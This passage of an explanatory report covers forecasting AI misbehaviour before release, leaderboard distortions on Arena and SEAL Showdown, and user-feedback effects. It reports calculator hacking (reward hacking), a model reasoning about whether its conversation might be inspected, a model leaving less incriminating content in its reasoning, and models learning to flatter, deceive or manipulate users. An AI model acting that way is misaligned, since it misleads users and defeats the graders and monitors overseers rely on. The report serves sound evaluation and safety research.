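Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Part of this difference is automatic, because a no-change forecast is more wrong the more a rate changes. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot. Still, it is useful to be warned before a launch that lying about tools is about to triple, and a developer can't learn that from last month's rate.

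OpenAI registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4, but the main results use new forecasts that it registered on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the April forecasts were still a fair test of the method, though they came too late to inform the decision to launch. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either the no-change forecast or Challenging Prompts.

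After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two errors in their comparison figures, both of which had favoured simulation. The corrections reduced simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts on rates to six of nine categories (p = 0.047), and the team says this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI considers it a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted.

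Simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, down from 11 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about three times that of GPT-5.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far developers can rely on the method in its current form.

Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit step. When OpenAI later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automated audit found this behaviour, so the company would have known about it before any user encountered it. It was the only significant new misbehaviour of this kind that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. The result is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behaviour, in a test run afterwards, so it doesn't show how often the audit would miss something.

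For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000. This assumes that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The conclusion fails if the audit can miss a pattern that appears a hundred times, and people missed the goblins for months even though each one was easy to see.

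### Unfaithful replay and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, for example when a search tool returns different results. It can also be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these causes, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on users' conversations with GPT-5.2, as in the forecast, and then on users' conversations with GPT-5.4.

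When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, the model and the traffic match real use, so any systematic difference from the real rate must come from the replay environment. The two simulations differ only in the conversations they use, so the gap between them must come from those conversations.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in that case (21 divided by 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves users, a problem they say they have since fixed. If they are right, that is good news for the method, because engineers can repair a faulty replay more easily than they can predict what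 people will ask next month.

Changes in traffic may make prediction harder for other releases. These four models were successive versions of one product, and people probably used them in much the same way. A model that can manage a user's calendar or work unattended overnight for the first time will attract requests that the old logs don't contain. Even with the same model, the rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. OpenAI took conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have been better.

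Neither comparison can reveal a mistake in the grading, because the same AI graders supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose a grader detects only half of all fabricated facts. If it flags 100 cases per 100,000 replies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is 200. The same problem arises if a grader wrongly flags acceptable replies at a constant rate. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, but agreement between forecast and outcome is not further evidence that they are accurate. People would have to label a sample of the conversations themselves to find errors that affect both.

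The graders also read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) to judge the categories that involve dishonesty. A reply that presents a guess as a fact looks the same as an honest mistake unless the reasoning shows that the model was guessing. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the graders will flag fewer cases whether or not the models have become more honest.

### Can the model tell a replay from a test?

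Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can make results misleading in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it recognises that the emails and bank accounts in the test are fake and nothing it does will hurt anyone.

OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify its own records as tests or real use. OpenAI also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), and for a broader habit called metagaming.

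| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task. In an example OpenAI published in March 2026, a model told not to use code for its calculations considered using it anyway, then decided against it because someone might inspect the conversation. It could reason this way without believing it was in a test. Such a model might behave worse wherever it thinks nobody is looking, including in real use.

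The traditional tests were easy to recognise because they contained exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that the model misclassified, people were trying out what it could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

The close match between 5.38% and 5.12% is reassuring but expected, because real and simulated conversations contain the same kinds of user messages and differ only in the last reply. A model that judges mainly by the user's messages will give nearly the same answer for both, even if it could identify the regenerated reply by comparing the two.

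In this experiment GPT-5.2 also replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model is given conversations that an older model wrote, and the difference might be noticeable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the writer matters by having six models rate how much real agent sessions from each of the six resembled real use. All six gave Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the highest ratings, although every session was real. Which model wrote a session explained about 11% of the variation in the scores.

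Li and colleagues then extended an earlier version of OpenAI's method by removing up to nine messages from the end of a conversation and having the judging model regenerate them. The identity of the model that wrote the beginning still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation, so regenerating the end doesn't remove that model's traces. The effect is probably smaller when one OpenAI model replays another's conversations, but we can't tell from OpenAI's experiment how much smaller.

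The same study suggests that newer models are better at recognising tests. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best in its family. If the 12 models in the main experiment were each given a random test and a random real conversation, they would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted, and they are reliable only if the models answer honestly.

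By September 2026 the problem had worsened. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that this made its tests much less useful. Conversations that look like ordinary use are therefore more valuable than they were a year earlier.

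OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, as they did in the June study, part of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour they missed.

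### Replaying agents

Chat is fairly easy to replay because most of what the model needs is in the conversation. Agent sessions are harder to replay because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file, running a program or querying a database, and each result depends on the state of those systems at that moment. By the time of the replay, someone may have edited the file or moved the database. Giving the unreleased model access to live systems isn't a good solution, because it could delete real data or leak real secrets, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to predict.

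OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tool results. When the agent asks to read a file, the simulator writes plausible contents for it. To reduce guessing, OpenAI gives the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. If the new agent makes exactly the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. If a command needs only the code, the simulator can run it in an isolated copy and report what happens.

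OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own employees. A judge built on GPT-5.4 was given the real ending of a session and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information in the simulation, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

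This result has two weaknesses. First, the simulator and the judge were both built on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed the kinds of mistakes the simulator makes. OpenAI reduced this risk by revising both over eight rounds, making the judge stricter as the simulator improved. Second, the original record is least useful when the new agent does something the old one never did, and new kinds of misbehaviour are most likely in those sessions.

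A better check is to compare the simulation's rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates were roughly the same, within the margin of error. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Companies that build products on these models can use a simpler version. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before customers use them. The agents choose which tools to use and in what order, but any tool that would change a customer's account returns a made-up result in the right format. A batch of 100 sessions takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that Nubank had set up without the component that reads tool calls.

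Most of Nubank's engineering work on the simulation went into connecting it to the bank's real systems, and staff have to keep updating it as those systems change. The bank uses simulation to choose which versions to try, then decides which to keep based on real customer outcomes. That seems sensible, because a crude simulation can reliably detect a broken tool but not a small difference in customer satisfaction.

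### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

OpenAI also tested how well outsiders could predict a new model's behavior using WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations that people shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of its newer models, then compared the rates of different behaviors in the new replies with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

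Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but not to reliably rank two models in one category.

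Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report similar results with OpenAI's older o3 model included. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, although no model in 2023 behaved that way. This result is important for the method because it means old conversations can reveal behavior that appeared only in later models.

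The collection is weaker on tasks that resemble agent work. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight categories of misalignment, which include those six, so the figure of 37 must come from a different calculation. Larger errors in those six categories are believable, but the figure isn't worth quoting without that warning.

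Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A judge who sees only a confident answer can't see the doubts in the model's reasoning.

Because WildChat is public, anyone can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of its prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates difficult scenarios. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97).

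The close agreement between Petri and WildChat is odd, because Petri tests for rare and serious misconduct while WildChat is full of homework and small talk. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely measure how good a model is in general, in which case their agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

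OpenAI could measure the errors in all these comparisons only because it had private logs to check against. Nobody has published the same check for another company's models. WildChat may also represent other products less well, since it came from ChatGPT users. OpenAI has encouraged other companies to run the comparison themselves, but they have commercial reasons to keep their logs private.

### How large a sample do rare failures need?

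Suppose a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in every 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one case in a random sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

So about nine times in ten, a simulation of that size would find nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the sample must be about three times the average interval between failures, which here means 30 million conversations. By the same rule, a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations has a 95% chance of including a failure only if it happens at least once in about 33,000 conversations.

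A behavior that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about 25 times a day on ChatGPT, assuming the 2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day and ten user messages per conversation.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes many more cases than noticing that it exists. If the sample contains k cases, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimated rate. With a single case, the true rate could be far lower than the estimate or several times higher. To reduce the standard error to 20% of the estimate, OpenAI would need about 25 cases, which would take 250 million simulated conversations if the failure occurs once in 10 million.

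Evaluators can do much better if they know where to look. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* finds that a small share of inputs tends to cause most of a model's failures, and proposes a method that learns to sample those inputs more often. Suppose that 1% of conversations, perhaps those about medicine doses, contain 90% of the failures. Within that 1%, the failure rate is

0.9 × (1/10,000,000) / 0.01 = 9 per million.

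A million conversations drawn only from this group would contain about nine failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 8,000. To get the failure rate for all traffic, the evaluator multiplies the group's rate by 0.01 and adds the estimated contribution of the other 99% of conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of targeted sampling as a future improvement. Since then, OpenAI has announced LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. But targeting requires some idea beforehand of which conversations are risky. If the failures are in the group that the evaluator samples least, targeting will make them harder to find.

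Past conversations can't reveal a failure that none of them could trigger, however many developers sample. For example, the first version of a model able to send money might send it to the wrong person, but no one asked its predecessor to make a payment. To find such failures before release, developers still need people to invent dangerous situations and test the model in them.

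## How do users' votes become a ranking, and what distorts it?

The public voting site Arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. An early version of its rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, reported more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models.

Visitors to Arena who compare two unnamed models can pick a winner or declare a tie. Visitors can also choose two models by name, but Arena leaves votes on those comparisons out of the ranking.

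### From votes to scores

The share of votes a model wins would be a poor score, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If two models have scores R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

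On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 15-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.0375)), or about 52% of votes, and a 107-point lead about 65%. A model can therefore rank several places above another and still lose to it almost half the time.

Software looks for the scores that make the users' votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the operator has to set the overall level arbitrarily.

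The method can also rank models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so A leads C by about 140 points and should win 69% of votes between them. That prediction could easily be wrong if voters compared A and B mainly on poems, and B and C mainly on code.

Every score is also an estimate with a margin of error. *Arena-Rank*, the code Arena publishes for its calculations, includes a sample ranking in which five neighbouring models score between 1061 and 1075. One of them, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has an interval from 1059 to 1075, which overlaps with the intervals of the other four, so it could be anywhere from first to fifth among them. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places the intervals allow.

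### What a score averages over

An Arena score combines votes on many kinds of prompt from people with different tastes. Suppose half the voters like short answers and choose A 80% of the time, while the other half like long ones and choose B 80% of the time. The two models get the same score, although each group clearly prefers one of them. If the share of voters who like short answers rises to 60%, A wins 56% of votes and leads by 42 points, even though neither model has changed.

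The mix of prompts on Arena has changed a lot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out tasks such as reviewing a long contract. About a fifth of the single-question prompts that the researchers received through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates.

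Changes to the site can alter the mix too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These chats have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. Arena found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. It corrected the scores for both biases.

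Arena's main chat ranking still uses votes. Some of its newer rankings instead use agents' behaviour in real sessions and, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, others use the predictions of reward models.

### Separating style from content

In August 2024, the research group then running the site tried to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, when many people's experience suggested otherwise. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its solution, called style control. The group added four features to the calculation: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With these features, the probability that A wins becomes

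P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γd))),

where β is a model's strength, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much voters reward that style. With four features there are four such terms. One unit of β equals about 174 Arena points.

The calculation can separate strength from style because each model's answers vary in style. If model A beats model B mainly when A's answer is longer, the calculation attributes those wins to length and lowers A's score. A's score hardly changes if it wins just as often with shorter answers.

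Arena reports that when the site applied this method, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone and emoji. This time Grok 3 and the experimental Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the coefficient for headers, 0.029.

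Length also matters in SEAL Showdown, a rival ranking based on users' votes and run by Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers that were 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of comparisons, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. After the company corrected for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat took the lead.

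Style control can correct too much. An answer to a tax question that mentions an important exception will be longer and better than one that omits it, but the calculation may attribute part of its advantage to users' preference for length. Scale AI's correction for loading time has a similar problem. Its users preferred slower answers, and the company suggests that they subconsciously took a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work. If the slower answers were in fact more thorough, the correction penalises models for quality.

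Correcting for style can also do too little, because it only removes the effects of features that someone has thought to count. It does nothing about a confident falsehood in a short, plain answer. The right correction also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena turned the correction off by default for its ranking of search models, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

### The Llama 4 episode

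In early April 2025, shortly after Meta released its Llama 4 models, Maverick appeared in second place on Arena. Users were confused because it seemed worse to them than lower-ranked models. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, explains that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which was slightly different from the one people could use.

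Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what Arena expected, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable Maverick to the site and promised to update its rules.

Voters apparently preferred the experimental version, and its high score may have measured that preference fairly. Nothing in this account suggests that the votes were fake. But someone who chose Maverick because of its rank would have received a model that those voters had never judged.

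### Private tests and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came out later the same month. Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested many models privately before releasing Llama 4. By their count, the main site hosted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Including the separate image-understanding ranking, Meta had 43. Developers could see how each variant scored, withdraw the weak ones and publish only the best result.

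Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say the study began after they noticed that one of their models was getting few comparisons. Their counts of private models are estimates, because they identified each anonymous model's maker by asking the model who had built it.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That weakens the charge of favouritism. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, so smaller developers could easily have missed this before.

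### How much does picking the best score help?

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 6 points. That is about what 3,000 votes would give against evenly matched opponents whose own scores are known. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is expected to be

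2.0 × 6 = 12 points too high.

This assumes that the variants are truly equal, that their errors are independent and roughly normal, and that the published score uses only votes from the private test.

A 12-point lead means winning 51.7% of votes, a difference too small for any user to notice. But in the *Arena-Rank* sample, 12 extra points would have lifted the lowest of the five neighbouring models past two of the others.

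New votes reduce the error. If the site combines the 3,000 test votes with 3,000 new ones, the expected excess halves to 6 points, and after 27,000 new votes it falls to 1.2. Arena is therefore right that the effect disappears with time, but it is largest at launch, when a high rank is most useful for publicity.

The excess also shrinks if some variants really are better. Suppose their true strengths have a standard deviation of 8 points. Their measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the highest is expected to be 20 points above the average. About 12.8 of those points reflect real strength and 7.2 are luck.

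A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced much larger gains, though their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much variation they had built in. It simulated 50 identical variants instead and reported a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Arena put the effect at a tenth of the claimed size in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which agrees reasonably well with the calculation above.

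To gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants, a company would need the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27. Chance alone wouldn't produce that much variation after a few thousand votes, so most of the gain would have to come from variants that Arena's voters preferred.

The team also tried this on the live site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point difference is ordinary noise with so few votes. But a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from it. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance alone.

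Private testing therefore probably helps developers more by showing them what Arena's voters like than by giving them a lucky score. Arena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers identify their best model. That is reasonable if the voters want what the eventual customers want. But if voters mainly reward a chatty manner, a developer who tests 27 variants will pick the chattiest one and consider it an improvement.

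### Unequal data and training for the test

More tests also give a developer more data, because it receives the prompts visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together 8.9%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%.

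Arena said the critique had undercounted open models by leaving out open-weight ones, and put their share at 40.9%. But the critique's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the total. Arena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That makes sense for a product, but it gives the leading companies more material to learn from.

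To see how useful Arena data could be, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model, differing only in the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They also tested the versions on MMLU, an academic benchmark, to check whether the model had improved more generally.

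| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (a reported gain of 112%), while MMLU scores didn't improve. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. The objection is sound. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the benefit of one kind of training. The MMLU result is also less damaging than it seems, because a model could become much better at conversation without gaining academic knowledge. The experiment does show that training on Arena's prompts can considerably improve a model's answers to similar prompts, as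 judged by GPT-4o.

The last major complaint was about retired models. The team found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can distort scores when the prompts change, because that model's results come only from the old prompts. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through a shift from one task to another changed the final order of all four. The team chose the simulation's win rates, so the result shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on Arena. The company agreed to mark retired models clearly.

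### What Arena changed

Arena has since revised its rules several times. The changes below come from its changelog and from two versions of its policy, LMArena (2025) and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Votes count for less if they involve models that appear very often. Stronger filters remove repeated prompts and attempts to make a model reveal its identity. |
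| September 2025 | The policy says that all developers may test several variants. Scores from private tests carry a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. Arena keeps a public list of retired models and discards votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. |
| By April 2026 | A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. It must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun. |

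The written confirmation addresses what happened with Llama 4, and the "preliminary" label at least warns readers that a score may be lucky. Arena has also moved towards showing all public models equally often. In 2025 its policy gave higher-scoring models more comparisons, but by April 2026 the chance of appearing was "typically uniform", with some adjustments.

Arena hasn't adopted the two reforms that would do most to reduce selective reporting. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test privately, such as three at a time. In October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allowed developers to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. It also said that Arena shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. Readers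 of the ranking still can't tell how many variants a developer tested before releasing a model.

### A different pool of voters

SEAL Showdown collects votes while people are using Scale AI's chat application. The application occasionally offers to compare a person's current model with another chosen at random, and the person can decline before seeing either answer. People therefore vote on the next reply in a conversation they were already having. The scores also come from a Bradley–Terry calculation.

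The report describes a broad audience of casual users. About 60% of them had voted three times or fewer, and only 12.4% of their prompts were about coding. But 88.6% have a college education and their median age is 31, so they are hardly typical of the public. Scale AI determined their education from their résumés, which people don't normally give to a chat application, so many of them may have some other connection with the company.

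Scale AI promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its rankings and to wait at least 60 days before sharing similar data. It ranks only models that are already public. These rules make it harder to train a model specifically to rank well, but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

Maverick did better against Gemini 2.5 Flash in the *Arena-Rank* sample than on Showdown. In the *Arena-Rank* sample, the experimental version was 6 points ahead of Flash. On Showdown in September 2025, the version Meta had released was 28 points behind Flash, and it was joint last of 26 models in the ranking Scale AI showed in March 2026. The voters and the model versions were both different, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from Meta's customisation.

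Comparing the same models on both leaderboards avoids that problem. DeepSeek's R1 (the May 2025 version) was 13 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Arena sample, but on Showdown in March 2026 Flash was 17th and R1 was 22nd. Differences in users' tastes, dates or opponents may explain the reversal. Scale AI's correction for loading time could also have contributed, because R1 reasons at length before it answers.

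Some models built for difficult problems also ranked surprisingly low on Showdown. In March 2026, GPT-5 Chat was 8th, while the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering was 24th. Scale AI had found in 2025 that Claude's extended reasoning helped on its users' hardest prompts but made little difference on the rest. Most of their prompts were fairly easy, so someone who needs a model for difficult engineering work would learn little from those votes.

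## When do users' reactions show whether a model did well?

Voters on Arena and SEAL Showdown only have to choose which of two answers they like better. People who use a model for work or advice also click thumbs up or down, thank the assistant, correct it or stop using it. A reaction can reflect four different things, though developers often treat these reactions as a measure of quality. Suppose a self-employed translator asks a chat assistant whether she can deduct her home office from her taxes.

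| What a reaction may reflect | In the translator's case | When she could know |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | She finds the answer clear and likes it | At once |
| Task success | She completes her tax return | That evening |
| Correctness | The law allows the deduction | When an accountant or the tax office checks it |
| Longer-term interest | A year later she is better off for having asked | Much later, if ever |

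If she clicks thumbs up, she'll probably do it within a minute, when she knows only whether she likes the answer. An assistant that wrongly told her to deduct her whole rent would satisfy her and let her finish her tax return. She might give a thumbs down to one that told her to ask an accountant, even if that was the right advice.

### Answers that users can't check

People often use a model for tasks they can't do or don't have time for, so they can't check the results either. In one week of 2026, agents on Arena's site wrote 40.3 million lines of code, about 1,000 per coding session (Arena, 2026). Few people will read 1,000 lines before clicking "approve". Most will open the program and see whether it seems to work, which tests a web page's layout fairly well but its security poorly.

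The usual training on human preferences can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers a model produced before and after this training. The later answers were no more correct, but people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems.

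Arena partly acknowledged the problem in July 2026, when it launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by users' preferences (Arena, 2026).

Even satisfaction is hard to measure when few people respond. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are happy with an answer and 100 are not. If 1% of the happy users click thumbs up and 10% of the unhappy ones click thumbs down, the approval rate is 9 out of 19, or 47%, although 90% of users were happy. A developer can still use approval rates to compare two versions of a model if each group's response rate is the same for both versions, but a new version may change who responds.

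### People prefer a model that takes their side

Some users like a bad answer because it agrees with them, even though they could recognise that it is bad. Cheng and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on this. They released *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* as a preprint in 2025 and published a longer version in *Science* in 2026.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. The models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side about half the time.

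Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to affirm them or to be more critical. In all three, the researchers randomly assigned which kind of answer each person got.

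Participants who got the flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated those answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Participants rated the flattering and non-flattering models about equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery. Making the wording less warm without changing the verdict made little difference.

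A developer who ran an A/B test on these two chatbots would have released the flattering one. With hundreds of thousands of users in each group, even a 1% difference in ratings would be easy to detect, and the difference between these two was several times larger.

The experiments only measured what people said they would do after one conversation, with no follow-up to see whether they apologised. Strangers on a forum can also misjudge a quarrel when they read only one side. But the finding about ratings doesn't depend on who was right in any quarrel, because the participants who got flattery were chosen at random.

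### What happens when developers train on reactions

Before any company had publicly admitted to such a problem, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how it could arise in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. The settings included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The model learned to manipulate and deceive, for example by encouraging harmful habits when users wanted it to.

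In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate these users while behaving well with nearly everyone else. A developer who tested it on typical users would have found little wrong. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

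The experiment used simulated users and a small model, so it could show only that this was possible. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was the first well-documented case in a major product, although the update made several changes besides adding a reward for thumbs-up ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to search about 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations for cases in which the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For instance, an assistant might confirm a conspiracy theory, or write a message that the user sends to a partner unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for such distortion got more thumbs up than average.

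The ratings changed when there were signs of actual harm. Approval fell below average if users had acted on the assistant's advice and seemed to regret it, or had adopted its moral judgement of someone. But users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to act on it, still gave high ratings. People can apparently correct their opinion of an answer once they discover that it harmed them, but those who still believe a falsehood haven't made that discovery. These are correlations, and people may give more thumbs up in personal conversations for other reasons.

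### Developers who felt faster and were slower

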